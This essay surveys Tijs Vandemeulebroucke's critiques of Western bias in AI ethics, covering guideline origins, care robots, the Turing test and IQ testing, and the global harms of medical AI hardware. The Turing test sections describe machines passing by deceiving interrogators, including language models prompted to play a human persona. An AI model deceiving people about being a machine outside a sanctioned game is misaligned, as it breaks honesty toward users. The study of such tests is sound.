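# Tijs Vandemeulebroucke on Western bias in AI ethics and a global ethics of AI

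## AI ethics principles and Vandemeulebroucke's early work, to 2022

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that asks how people should design, use and govern artificial intelligence. Much of it takes the form of lists of principles, which governments, companies, universities and campaign groups published in large numbers in the late 2010s. They usually meant these principles to apply to everyone, for example that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and respectful of human choice. Most of the people who wrote them worked in the Global North, the richer and politically dominant countries. Few worked in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries, which some writers call the majority world because most people live there. This imbalance raises the question of whose ethics the principles represent.

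The philosopher and bioethicist Tijs Vandemeulebroucke came to this question from the ethics of care. According to the University of Bonn's *Dr. Tijs Vandemeulebroucke* (2022), Vandemeulebroucke earned degrees in theology and philosophy at KU Leuven in Belgium, completed a doctorate there in 2019 with the thesis *The Use of Socially Assistive Robots in the Care for Older Adults*, and moved to Germany in 2021. The new post was at the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab, which the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe founded that November. Sustainable AI is van Wynsberghe's term for work on the ecological and social effects of AI over its whole life cycle, including hardware production and the waste hardware leaves. Vandemeulebroucke has since left Bonn and is listed as an "independent researcher" in *The Leuven Ethical Question Framework* (Vandemeulebroucke, Denier and colleagues, 2026).

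### Principles borrowed from medicine

Many of the AI lists resemble the list used in principlism, an older approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Principlism rests on four principles: respect for autonomy (patients decide about their own treatment), beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). A doctor with a hard case works out what each principle requires and weighs those requirements against one another. People who disagree about moral theory can still use the list together, which helps explain its appeal to committees.

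AI ethics adopted the four principles of medical ethics and added others. According to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 guidelines in 2019 and found eleven recurring principles. These included all four medical principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 86% of the documents, followed by justice (81%), non-maleficence and responsibility (71% each) and privacy (56%). Transparency addresses a problem particular to AI, since a machine-learning system can reach a result that even its makers struggle to explain.

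Principles taken from medical ethics may not work for AI. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles this general need interpretation in every case, and that AI lacks the shared goal and long record of earlier decisions that guide interpretation in medicine. In medicine the shared goal is the patient's well-being. The goals of an advertising platform and its users may differ, whereas those of a hospital and its patients mostly align. This objection would hold even if every country had contributed equally to writing the principles, so it does not address whose ethics they represent.

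### Where the guidelines came from

Corrêa and colleagues, a team based mostly at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, tried to establish who had written which AI ethics principles. They merged two public collections, one of 167 documents and one of 90, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more, ending up with 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members read each document and recorded its country, institution, year and principles. One person then reviewed all the records against the same criteria.

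| Origin (selected) | Documents | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 63 | 31.5% |
| United States | 58 | 29% |
| East Asia | 23 | 11.5% |
| Canada | 11 | 5.5% |
| Latin America | 7 | 3.5% |
| Africa | 1 | 0.5% |

Western Europe, the United States and Canada together account for 132 documents, or two-thirds. The United Kingdom alone produced 24, more than three times the total for Latin America.

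These numbers probably overstate the imbalance. The team could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so a guideline that existed only in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic could not be included. The sample has 11 documents from China, although Chinese researchers published more AI papers in 2019 than American researchers did. It has one document from Africa, although 17 African Union states had data protection laws and Mauritius had a national AI strategy. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that African debate on the subject exists in forms their search was not designed to find.

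The count describes the literature that Vandemeulebroucke and others were reacting to in the early 2020s, but it is weak evidence of who writes AI law in 2026. Some 129 of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before generative AI reached the public, and only 4.5% of the sample proposed binding rules.

### Three charges

People who call AI ethics "Western" may mean any of three things, and the three need different evidence.

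They may mean that the authors are Western. The regional counts are directly relevant to this charge, and the fairly obvious remedy is to include more people from outside the West in the drafting.

Critics who call AI ethics Western may mean that its concepts are Western. On this view, ideas such as the self-determining individual developed in European and North American thought, and guidelines that use them bring its assumptions to other parts of the world. Writers who make this argument often speak of coloniality, meaning patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and outlast it. Many of them prefer a relational ethics, which starts from the ties between people, and sometimes between people and nature, rather than from the separate individual. Counting how many guidelines come from each region cannot settle this, because the place where a guideline is written doesn't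 determine which concepts it uses. A committee in Nairobi, for example, could write one based entirely on individual consent.

Or they may mean that ethicists ignore effects elsewhere. Someone can accept that autonomy and justice are valid for all human beings and still object that ethicists apply them to the patient in the clinic but not to the family living beside the mine that supplied the computer's metal.

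The review by Corrêa and colleagues also contains some evidence on concepts. The five most common principles were the same in North America and Europe. Asia's top five differed only in that doing good and avoiding harm came fifth, with 74%, and accountability came sixth. This similarity could reflect shared values, but it could equally reflect later authors copying earlier lists. Authors may also use the same word but disagree about its meaning. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example from Jessica Fjeld's team, who compared a Chinese white paper on AI standards with an Indian strategy paper. Both endorsed privacy, but the Chinese authors allowed that AI might gather more information about people than they had agreed to give, while the Indian authors wanted the public to understand data collection well enough to consent to it.

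### From the care home to the supply chain

Vandemeulebroucke's early work began with older people in Flanders and the robots that might one day look after them, not with disputes between North and South. In *The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged-Care Settings*, which reached print in 2020, Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans (2019) discussed robots that help people by interacting socially, for instance through speech or gesture. They wanted to know how anyone should decide whether such a robot belongs in a care home.

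They sorted earlier answers into two traditions. Universalist ethicists, among them the principlists, derive rules from an idealised picture of care and then test the robot against them. They treat the robot as neutral, so that only its use can be right or wrong. Particularist ethicists begin with care as people practise it, and hold that a robot changes what carers and residents regard as good care. The authors concede that the division is rough, since a principlist can be very attentive to context. They care about whether the ethicist sees the robot as a detached object of judgment or as something that shapes the judgment.

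If context matters this much, the intuitions of the people concerned are a source of moral knowledge. In an earlier focus-group study with 59 older adults, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues had found that participants discussed robots through their views of society, care homes and being old. Research elsewhere had shown that older people often imagine the proper user of a care robot as someone lonelier or more confused than themselves, partly to distance themselves from their own worries. Survey data can record this image but cannot explain it, and the authors argue that an explanation requires asking how a society regards its old people.

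The paper draws its theory from three philosophers. Margaret Urban Walker argues that people work out morality together, by accounting to one another for their responsibilities, and that ideology shapes their intuitions in ways open discussion can reveal. Joan Tronto, a theorist of the ethics of care, traces how care lost its standing. Slaves, servants and women did most of it, and moral theorists came to identify morality with public reason. A footnote adds Tronto's account of the Scottish Enlightenment, in which the widening reach of politics led thinkers away from local moral feelings and towards universal rules. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, argues that engineering alone never determines the form of a device. For example, microphones and loudspeakers make a talking robot possible, but whether a care robot ought to talk is a question for society.

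The practical proposal is that care homes should hold discussions in which residents and carers have equal standing with managers, policy makers and designers, and that these discussions should shape the robot's design or use. Residents who dislike a talking robot might get a silent one, or one that speaks only during physiotherapy. A home might also decide to have no robot and to value care work more highly.

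The article supports only one of the three charges, the one about concepts, and only in a general form. If moral rules come out of particular times and places, then so do rules presented as universal, and critics may ask about their history. But the authors do not compare continents. They write in a Flemish context and rely on North American thinkers. Their discussions also leave out the people who mine the metals or dismantle the discarded robots, which is hard to justify in a process that draws its authority from including those affected. The authors come close to this problem twice, when they mention the environmental impact of robots as a topic that intuitions might open up, and when they ask in passing whether the ethics of aged care could grow into "a global ethics on technology".

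By 2022 that passing question had become the main one. Early that year Vandemeulebroucke, Alice Cavolo and Chris Gastmans published a short commentary on psychiatric consultations by video that distinguished an "ethics of carefulness" from an "ethics of desirability". *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability* (Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe, 2022) then applied the distinction to AI guidelines. Larissa Bolte wrote the first draft, and all three authors developed the ideas.

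Bolte and colleagues' test case was a report by two German organisations, the Institute for Ecological Economy Research and AlgorithmWatch, with 13 criteria for judging the sustainability of an AI system. They welcomed it as the first policy document, to their knowledge, to put sustainability at the centre, but they also found in it two habits of the wider field. The first is relying on a checklist. With 13 separate criteria, it is unclear whether a good score on energy use makes up for a bad one on working conditions, or how many criteria a system must meet to be called "sustainable".

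The deeper habit is the ethics of carefulness, which works "from inside the technological paradigm". Such an ethicist takes the arrival of AI as given and asks only how to build and use it safely, so society and nature have to adapt to the technology. Bolte and colleagues see two signs of this in the German report. Its definition of sustainable AI is mostly a list of harms to avoid and doesn't describe what AI would be good for. Its test also applies to one system at a time, so every system could pass while the total energy that AI consumes across the world kept rising.

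Under an ethics of desirability, people first ask whether, given the AI already in use, there is good reason to build a system at all. On this view, AI's present direction is one of several possible paths, and the people with power who chose it could change it. Feenberg gives the example of a house that faces the sun. Once builders aim to save energy, a single design feature provides shelter, warmth and light, and the ethical aim is no longer a costly extra. Bolte and colleagues want to give a say in which path is desirable to those whom guidelines seldom consider, including the natural environment and communities affected by AI's production or waste.

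This is mainly an argument about effects elsewhere, and the guidelines of the period support it. Only 14 of the 84 documents in Jobin's review addressed sustainability, and Bolte and colleagues found only one that referred to AI's ecological footprint. The demand that weaker parties be heard also gives some support to the charge about authorship. The argument does not show that carefulness is a Western idea, since a ministry anywhere could treat AI as inevitable and ask only for safeguards.

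The positive half is weaker. The sunlit house works as an example because its builders have already agreed on what they want, but there is no such agreement about AI. Bolte and colleagues propose sustainability as the common aim, which they define as the capacity of a complex system to keep its organisation and structure over time. They admit that this definition is only descriptive. It fits a growth economy as well as a forest, and deciding which of the two deserves to last would require a further moral theory, which they leave to later work. They also grant that judging single systems has an advantage, because it shows which developer or user must act.

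The third early piece, *The Need for a Global Approach to the Ethical Evaluation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, returned to medicine. In it, Vandemeulebroucke, Yvonne Denier and Gastmans replied to *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* by McCradden, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), published in the same issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. McCradden and colleagues proposed that hospitals treat machine learning as a matter for research ethics. They adapted the existing rules of clinical research to cover a system's whole development cycle while keeping the protection those rules give individuals. The opening of the reply, which the directory PhilPeople reproduces, credits them with identifying various gaps.

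The reply again cites Tronto and Feenberg, along with research on the social and environmental complications of mining metals for the energy transition, and books and articles on what climate change and species loss mean for bioethics. These problems fall outside the scope of research ethics, which protects the people whose bodies or data a study uses. A villager whose water a mine has polluted, for example, is not a trial participant and has no claim on the hospital's ethics committee. Denier, Gastmans and Vandemeulebroucke had already included a global level in an evaluation framework they developed in Leuven in 2021.

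Samuel and a co-author (2022) reached a similar view at the same time, arguing that research ethics relies on individualised notions of risk and should make room for environmental sustainability. A practical objection to both proposals is that a committee reviewing software for predicting sepsis seldom knows where the metals in the servers came from, and could do little about it if it did. This counts against giving the whole task to hospital committees, but does not refute the claim that somebody should do it.

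The reply concerns the charge about effects. "Global" in its title refers to the reach of healthcare AI's consequences, and an evaluator could trace those consequences to every mine and scrapyard without changing medicine's four principles. Vandemeulebroucke took up the charge about concepts in a 2023 paper, written with different co-authors, on the idea of intelligence built into AI.

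## The Turing test, IQ testing and colonial history, 2023

In *Mind who's testing*, published online in 2023 and in print in 2025, Fischbach, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe argue that the dominant ideas of intelligence in AI carry value judgements from the Global North, and that developers who apply those ideas elsewhere without examining them risk seriously harming vulnerable people. They object to treating one version of intelligence as valid for everyone, not to the concept itself.

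The dispute is about what deserves to be called intelligence and has little to do with AI's abilities. The argument would be unaffected even if a system could prove theorems and write software better than any person. It might become more urgent, since more people would have to live with the system and its standards.

### Intelligence as a social construct

Fischbach and colleagues call intelligence a social construct. They mean that the word names a set of mental capacities that a particular society values, rather than a single quantity that exists in the same form everywhere and that a test can simply measure. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once, so calling someone intelligent both reports an ability and praises it.

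The authors accept the widely held view in psychology that all cultures share the same underlying mental processes. Cultures differ in which of these processes they count as intelligence, how much weight they give each one, and what behaviour they take as a sign of it. Here the authors rely on the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who separates explicit theories of intelligence, which researchers write down to build tests, from implicit ones, which everybody uses when judging people. Test designers have implicit theories too, and these affect their tests.

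Speed is the paper's clearest example. The IQ tests common in North America reward quick answers, whereas people in Uganda see taking time to think as a sign of intelligence. Suppose two candidates could each solve all twenty puzzles in a test, but one grew up learning that rushing is foolish. If the test is timed, that candidate might leave the last five blank and get a lower score. The two would score differently because one is more familiar with what the testers expect, even though they are equally good at puzzles.

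### From a school test to a ranking of peoples

The paper's history of IQ testing begins in France at the start of the twentieth century. Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon devised tasks that drew on attention, memory, judgement and similar abilities to find out which schoolchildren needed special teaching. Binet compared each child's results with the average for each age to assign a "mental age". In 1912 William Stern divided mental age by actual age and set the norm at 100, so that a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 120. Lewis Terman turned this work into the Stanford-Binet scale, the standard test for much of the century. David Wechsler later compared people with the wider population instead, because mental age stops rising in adulthood.

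Others used the scores to defend existing hierarchies. Terman suggested that tests could show the supposed inferiority of women, Black people and the poor, which would justify rule by educated white men. Stern admitted that there was no empirical reason to think poorer people less intelligent, but he found the idea rather convincing. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray ranked ethnic groups by cognitive ability and attributed the differences mostly to genes. Fischbach and colleagues reject this claim as scientifically unverifiable.

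The authors draw on Stephen Cave to connect this record to colonial rule. Aristotle argued that people with lesser minds were slaves by nature and benefited from having a master. According to Cave, this reasoning mattered little in medieval Europe but became useful again when Europeans needed to justify conquest and enslavement. On this account, IQ testing made an old ranking of people look like a measurement, so the authors treat it as part of what decolonial writers call coloniality.

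The paper is strongest on the record of misuse and less complete in explaining the scores. The authors write that testing mainly benefited people who had much in common with the tests' developers, but they also report that Herrnstein and Murray placed East Asians at the top, using tests designed in Europe and America. Schooling and income, which Stern had already considered, must matter as well. The authors also doubt the existence of *g*, the general factor of intelligence that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Calling intelligence a construct challenges only the step from this correlation to a single thing that deserves the name, not the correlation itself.

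### The Turing test and its three biases

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the "imitation game" in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, an interrogator puts written questions to two hidden respondents, a person and a machine, and then decides which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, while the machine has to pass for the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Because he offered this as a forecast, later researchers have set their own pass marks. Fischbach and colleagues use the common standard, under which the machine passes if interrogators identify it correctly no more than half the time.

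They chose the Turing test because it came at the start of AI research and influenced much of what followed. They see a parallel with IQ testing, since both can present one group's idea of intelligence as a general standard. They find three biases in the Turing test.

The test is restricted to written language, so the interrogator can observe verbal skill and logical reasoning, which rank high in Northern ideas of intelligence, but cannot fully observe the emotional, social or moral abilities that matter more in many collectivist societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this sort of complaint by pointing out that Turing thought a machine's ability to converse like a person gives us good grounds to think it intelligent, but never claimed that everything intelligent must be able to converse. Fischbach and colleagues partly concede this when they allow that competent language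 might be sufficient for intelligence though not necessary. Their criticism therefore applies less to Turing than to researchers who treat the test as a goal for the whole field.

Another bias concerns deception, since a machine can pass only by misleading the interrogator. The authors report that in most cultures, and especially in Asia and Africa, people regard moral integrity as an important sign of intelligence. They grant that bluffing within an agreed game is not immoral, but object to treating the ability to bluff as an achievement of intelligence. A machine that refused to lie would fail as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. This shows that the test is narrow, but it is weaker evidence that the test is Northern, because many Europeans and Americans dislike deception too.

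The authors give most attention to what they call the casting problem, which is that the result depends on who plays. An interrogator tends to assume that the more familiar-seeming respondent is the human. If the human respondent comes from a different culture, their answers may seem odd, and the interrogator may instead choose a machine whose designers prepared it for this kind of interrogator. Unlike the other two biases, this one can be remedied within the test by repeating it with more varied people.

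Their evidence is the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. Its published list of judges included few women and few people of colour. All the judges lived in English-speaking countries, and most were academics. But the prize did not represent AI research well. Leading researchers regularly called it an embarrassment, and it no longer existed when the paper appeared. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the organisers ended it in 2020 without ever awarding the grand prize.

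### Who judged the machines that passed

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen have since produced much better evidence, in a 2025 study where each interrogator chatted with a person and a language model at the same time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, when the researchers instructed the models to play a particular character, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without that instruction, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

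Nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates at UC San Diego and the others paid participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. This is a broader group than the Loebner judges, but the researchers used two populations to check that their result was robust, not to compare cultures. The students were slightly better at telling the human from the machine, possibly because they could ask each other about shared experiences and life on campus. This fits the casting problem, since Fischbach and colleagues had predicted that the machine would be easier to spot when both humans came from the same background. The study did not test their more worrying prediction, that interrogators would mistake a culturally unfamiliar person for the machine.

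Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, further support the idea that whether an AI passes the Turing test depends partly on the judge. They asked more than 3,800 people to compare human and AI answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. On a scale where zero means guessing, people's ability to pick out the AI answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.09 as a judge on the same kind of task, and a simple statistical model using features such as typing errors and punctuation separated the two sources with about 92% accuracy, so the text still contained differences that people mostly missed. People who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but the study did not measure culture.

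The 2025 results also create a difficulty for the paper. According to the paper, the test suited reasoning and verbal skill and left little room for social ability. Bergen gives nearly the opposite explanation for the passes, that the models succeeded by making mistakes as a person would and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If Bergen is right, the complaint about written language is somewhat weaker, but the casting problem is somewhat more serious, because what seems humanlike to a Californian student may not seem so to a farmer in Uganda.

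### How a narrow test might cause harm

The paper applies the Turing test to the wider world by treating the interrogator as a stand-in for the customer. Companies design products for the people they expect to buy them. If those people are mostly wealthy and from the Global North, the products will suit them best and benefit others less, including the workers in Africa who label the training data. This familiar problem of unequal benefit can be explained without a theory of intelligence.

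The authors' more distinctive fear is that people will have to adapt to the machine. Once employers and officials rely on AI, those who use it must accept the assumptions built into it, and over time they may give up their ideas of what an intelligent person is like. The authors see an early form of this in "reversed" Turing tests, where a person has to pass a machine's test, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A puzzle that requires users to pick out motorcycles but not mopeds is harder for someone whose language has one word for both. The authors expect worse from automated job interviews, where candidates would do well to display whatever kind of intelligence the program rewards.

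The link between the two histories is weakest here. IQ tests ranked people and institutions acted on the rankings, whereas the Turing test ranks machines and can harm people only if someone later uses the machine as a standard for them. Automated hiring makes that plausible, but the paper documents no community that has changed its idea of intelligence because of AI, so its warning that whole ways of life may vanish is a forecast.

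### The missing words in the EU AI Act

The authors note, as a sign of Northern priorities, that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act never uses the words "racism", "colonialism", "exploitation" or "Global South" in its 108 pages, and names no continent but Europe. Legislators adopted the final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) after three years of negotiation. Its opening recitals have a similar focus, with the stated aims of protecting people against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union" and developing AI in line with "Union values".

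Missing words are weak evidence about what a law does. The Act protects the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids racial discrimination, so a court can use it against racist systems even if the word "racism" never appears. Likewise, legislators could have mentioned the "Global South" in a recital without changing anything for people who live there. It is more useful to ask whom the rules leave out. The campaign coalition behind EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024) objected that the Act did not address how systems from EU companies affect people outside the EU. Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, points out that the Act's limits on surveillance in publicly accessible spaces do not cover border zones. These gaps support the authors' complaint better than their word count does. A July 2026 amendment mainly postponed duties for high-risk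 systems, banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate images and reduced paperwork for smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Does a biased origin make a concept wrong?

An idea can come from one place and work well in another. The decimal numerals that Europeans use came from India, for example, and they work well in European bookkeeping. Rejecting a concept only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The paper's own history of IQ testing shows the danger. Binet began with a fairly kind purpose and the worst uses of his test came later, so the test's origin was a poor guide to the harm it would do.

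A concept's origins can still be a reason for suspicion. If people adopted it largely because it justified their power, their belief in it is poor evidence that it is sound, and someone should look for independent support. Fischbach and colleagues also argue, without relying on origins, that a test may measure one thing where people know its conventions and something else where they don't. Researchers can check this by giving the same test in several places and comparing what the scores predict. The authors cite psychologists on such differences but report no such comparison for an AI system.

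They acknowledge that they examined only the Turing test, and they call for similar studies of other approaches. They also concede in a note that the test's importance in current research is open to question. They decline to choose between moral relativism and universalism, but that neutrality is hard to maintain because they call the reproduction of colonial oppression unacceptable, presumably meaning everywhere.

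The Turing test still comes up in public debate about whether AI has reached general intelligence, but developers now judge their systems mostly by benchmarks and completed work. The casting problem remains wherever people write the questions or rate the answers, because those people also have implicit theories of intelligence. It hardly applies to a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, or to a program that either runs or crashes. The remaining cultural question there is why success in mathematics and programming should count as intelligence in general, when skill at settling a family quarrel might count for more in another society. More varied judges or higher scores would not settle that question.

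## Five levels of ethical analysis and the critique of extraction, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 paper dealt with ideas that AI carries from one society to another. In the single-author article *The ethics of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare and medicine* (2024), Vandemeulebroucke returned to the physical harm that AI does far from where people use it. Vandemeulebroucke criticised medical ethicists for judging AI mostly by what happens in the clinic and overlooking people whose health suffers when AI systems are built, powered or thrown away.

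### Whose health?

Vandemeulebroucke begins with how doctors, ethicists and policy makers describe medical AI, because their idea of it affects what they think can go wrong. They usually describe it as a machine that imitates intelligent behaviour and works with some independence. They also tend to picture it as a separate tool in one clinic, organisation or society, which Vandemeulebroucke calls the local isolationist view. On this view, a system seems to arrive finished, and the hospital only has to adjust to it.

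One sign of this view is the word "our". People discuss what AI will do for our health and our hospitals without saying who "we" are. Good results in a hospital in Antwerp are enough to justify the system if "we" are its patients and staff, but not if "we" includes a family living beside a copper mine.

Vandemeulebroucke believes that most ethical analyses of medical AI take the local view, but he bases this on a selection of reviews and guidelines, not on a count. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, one of the most cited documents, is a partial exception because it calls for AI that suits poorer countries as well as rich ones and for designers to keep their systems' ecological footprint small.

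### AI as a world object

The alternative is to see an AI system as a world object, a technology whose production and use affect societies and the environment worldwide. Van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke, Bolte and Nachid described AI this way in 2022, drawing on Feenberg and the French philosopher Michel Serres. They identified three connected global networks that every AI system depends on.

The socio-environmental network consists of the raw materials and workers needed to make and distribute the hardware. The socio-material network covers the development of technical parts such as chips, and the relations between people and technology that make this development possible. The digital network is the software and the work of building, tuning and using it. A copper miner belongs to the socio-environmental network, a chip designer to the socio-material one and a programmer to the digital one.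 The boundaries are loose, since a worker who assembles servers could fit into either of the first two. Ethicists who take the local view consider only the last part of the digital network, where a doctor uses the program.

### One hospital, five levels

Vandemeulebroucke proposes five levels of ethical analysis to cover all three networks: individual-relational, organisational, societal, global and historical. The first four come from the 2022 commentary with Denier and Gastmans, and the historical level from a chapter on care robots that Vandemeulebroucke published the same year. The wider levels include the narrower ones, so the analysis still covers the usual questions of medical ethics.

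In her 2022 article *Multi scale ethics*, Melanie Smallman also called on ethicists to consider healthcare AI at different scales. Vandemeulebroucke cites the article as one of the few works to have begun exploring the climate impact of medical AI, not as a source for the five levels.

Suppose the Antwerp hospital wants to buy a system that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours. At the individual-relational level, an ethicist looks at the patient, the radiologist and the relationship between them. The system needs a steady supply of scans, which puts patients' privacy at risk. Patients and doctors may lose influence over a decision that the software has already partly made, and radiologists who spent years learning to spot tumours may feel demoted. Vandemeulebroucke thinks the principles of medical ethics, with additions such as transparency, work well here because they give people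 a common language for weighing the pros and cons.

At the organisational level, the hospital's managers have to consider how staff will respond to the software. Some may trust it too readily because it is a machine (automation bias), and others may distrust it for the same reason. The managers also have to decide which tasks the software should do, given the hospital's own idea of good care. Vandemeulebroucke repeats a warning about competition from the ethicists Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley. If using a worse system harms patients, every hospital seems obliged to buy the best one and replace it as soon as a better one comes out.

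The societal level covers the region or country. If the developers trained the system mostly on scans of men from large cities, it may miss tumours in women and in people from the countryside. If hospitals across Belgium bought it, they would repeat the long-standing neglect of these patients on a larger scale. The supplier would also gain power over hospitals that came to depend on its software.

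At the global level, the ethicist examines where the hardware comes from and where it ends up. Miners dug up the gold, silver and copper in the servers, often in poor working conditions, and the mines may have polluted the local soil, air and water. When the hospital replaces its equipment, the old machines may go to informal scrapyards, where workers, many of them women and children, burn the parts or soak them in chemical baths. People near the mines and scrapyards face higher risks of cancer and lung damage. They are also among the least likely to benefit from such a system, for example because they lack reliable electricity.

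At the historical level, Vandemeulebroucke looks mainly to the future, asking what kind of medicine and what kind of world people want to leave to later generations. This question draws on intergenerational justice, the idea that the living owe something to people not yet born. For example, if the hospital stops training radiologists to read scans unaided, their successors will find it hard to give up the system, even if it turns out that it harms the environment too much. Vandemeulebroucke therefore recommends precaution while hospitals can still change course.

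The main advantage of going through all five levels is seeing how they connect. The duty to buy the best system looks admirable at the organisational level, but if every hospital follows it, hospitals will replace their equipment sooner and produce more waste. A hospital committee that considered only its own patients would have no reason to notice this.

### How large are the costs?

Vandemeulebroucke cites estimates that the world produced 53.6 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2019, that formal waste systems handled only 17.4% of it, and that the total would reach 74.7 million tonnes a year by 2030. These numbers were already a little old when the article appeared. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* put the total for 2022 at 62 million tonnes, with 22.3% formally collected and recycled, and forecast 82 million tonnes for 2030. The recycled share had risen, but the amount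 outside formal recycling had grown from about 44 to 48 million tonnes.

Vandemeulebroucke also reports that one of the world's largest chipmakers used up to 63 million tons of water in 2019, increasing the risk of local droughts, and that healthcare produces nearly 5% of greenhouse gas emissions.

None of these figures isolates medical AI. Electronic waste includes refrigerators and televisions, chips also go into phones and cars, and the emissions figure covers everything hospitals do. Some of the energy studies that Vandemeulebroucke cites concern large language models, and a program that reads chest scans may be much smaller. The figures show that electronics do serious environmental harm, but not whether the Antwerp hospital's purchase would add much to it. A system that caught tumours earlier might save energy by sparing patients long treatment.

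This should not reassure the hospital too much, because every buyer can call its own share negligible and the shares still add up. Hospitals that use language models to write notes and letters also depend on the large data centres that those energy studies describe.

According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Extractive AI*, companies often mine cobalt, nickel, lithium and other minerals essential to AI in conflict zones with lax labour rules, using methods that contaminate groundwater and destroy habitats. *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence* studies groups in Chile that oppose a Google data centre in Santiago and lithium extraction in the Atacama Desert, on the territory of the Indigenous Lickan Antay people.

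The Chilean study also covers the ethical ideas of affected communities, which are missing from Vandemeulebroucke's article. The article presents these communities mostly as people whose health is in danger. The study proposes using the Chilean groups' ethical ideas about water and land to complement the top-down, quantitative methods common in work on sustainable AI.

### A local ethics, but not a Western one

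Vandemeulebroucke faults principlism for focusing on individuals and a single place, and for treating AI as inevitable, as the "ethics of carefulness" does. In this article, he does not criticize principlism for being Western. He draws his theory from Serres, Feenberg and two writers on global bioethics, all of whom worked in Europe or North America, and uses no non-Western tradition.

The bioethicist Henk ten Have argues that focusing almost exclusively on individuals has taught people to see health as a private condition and a private responsibility. Another bioethicist, Van Rensselaer Potter, complained in 1988 that many people had forgotten the original purpose of bioethics, which was to combine human values with ecological facts. Vandemeulebroucke thinks this is still true of most debates about medical AI.

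As with the 2022 commentary, a principlist could accept nearly all of this and apply the same principles to more people. The disagreement is largely about what principlists do in practice, which still matters because principles don't protect miners unless someone applies them to miners.

Vandemeulebroucke also gives no rule for weighing one level against another, which is a more serious gap. Suppose the Antwerp system would find twenty extra tumours a year but needs a room full of new servers. The hospital could use the five levels to identify which effects to consider, but not to decide how many tumours would justify how much mining. Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe had criticised the German sustainability checklist for the same gap in 2022. In practice the hospital would probably favour the patient every time, since doctors have a strong duty to their patients and no comparable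 duty to strangers near a mine.

A hospital could make some choices without such a rule, such as keeping its servers longer, asking for parts that technicians can repair, or choosing a smaller program that works equally well. For harder cases, Vandemeulebroucke endorses ten Have's view that ethics is also a task for communities, states and transnational organisations. They could set conditions for every supplier at once, which one hospital cannot do.

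### The extractivist blind spot

In *Being Blinded by the Concrete* (2025), Vandemeulebroucke, Pelger and Bolte traced this neglect to the "empirical turn" in the philosophy of technology, the move by philosophers such as Don Ihde, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Feenberg towards studying concrete devices instead of technology in general. Such a philosopher might sit with the Antwerp radiologists and observe how they look at a scan once the software has marked it. This work can reveal a good deal about how a device affects its users. But because the study begins with a device already in use, the philosopher has no particular reason to ask where it came from.

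According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the authors argue that technological objects have become world objects, and that philosophers who focus on concrete devices lack the concepts to account for the resulting damage to nature. They say these philosophers overlook extractivism, which means taking materials, labour or data from a place for the benefit of others while the damage stays behind. They also think this technology ethics encourages people to look for technical solutions, because it does not address the economics of extraction.

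Others had already made parts of this complaint. Verbeek and Pieter Lemmens disagreed in 2015 over whether philosophers must study technologies at the level of single devices. Blok (2022), in *The Ontology of Technology Beyond Anthropocentrism and Determinism*, called climate change "the blind spot of contemporary philosophy of technology". Vandemeulebroucke, Pelger and Bolte focused on extraction itself and looked for a remedy in Māori philosophy.

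The Māori concepts in the discussion include *whakapapa*, or genealogy, and *kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship. *Worlds Apart, Te Ao Māori and Western Worldviews in Aotearoa, New Zealand* explains that *whakapapa* connects all living and non-living things through layers of relationship and guides how people should behave. Applied to a server, *whakapapa* might mean that the ore, the river beside the mine and the people who live there are its relatives and part of what it is, so a description that omitted them would be incomplete.

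This adds non-Western thought to the argument about extraction, which had none in the 2024 article. The authors draw on Indigenous traditions because these are distant from the extractivist ways of thinking that arose in the Global North. Distance alone is a fairly weak reason, since a tradition can be free of one mistake and still be wrong about other things. The concepts have to be useful in their own right, for example by helping philosophers notice harms they would otherwise miss.

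### Hopster's commentary and the reply

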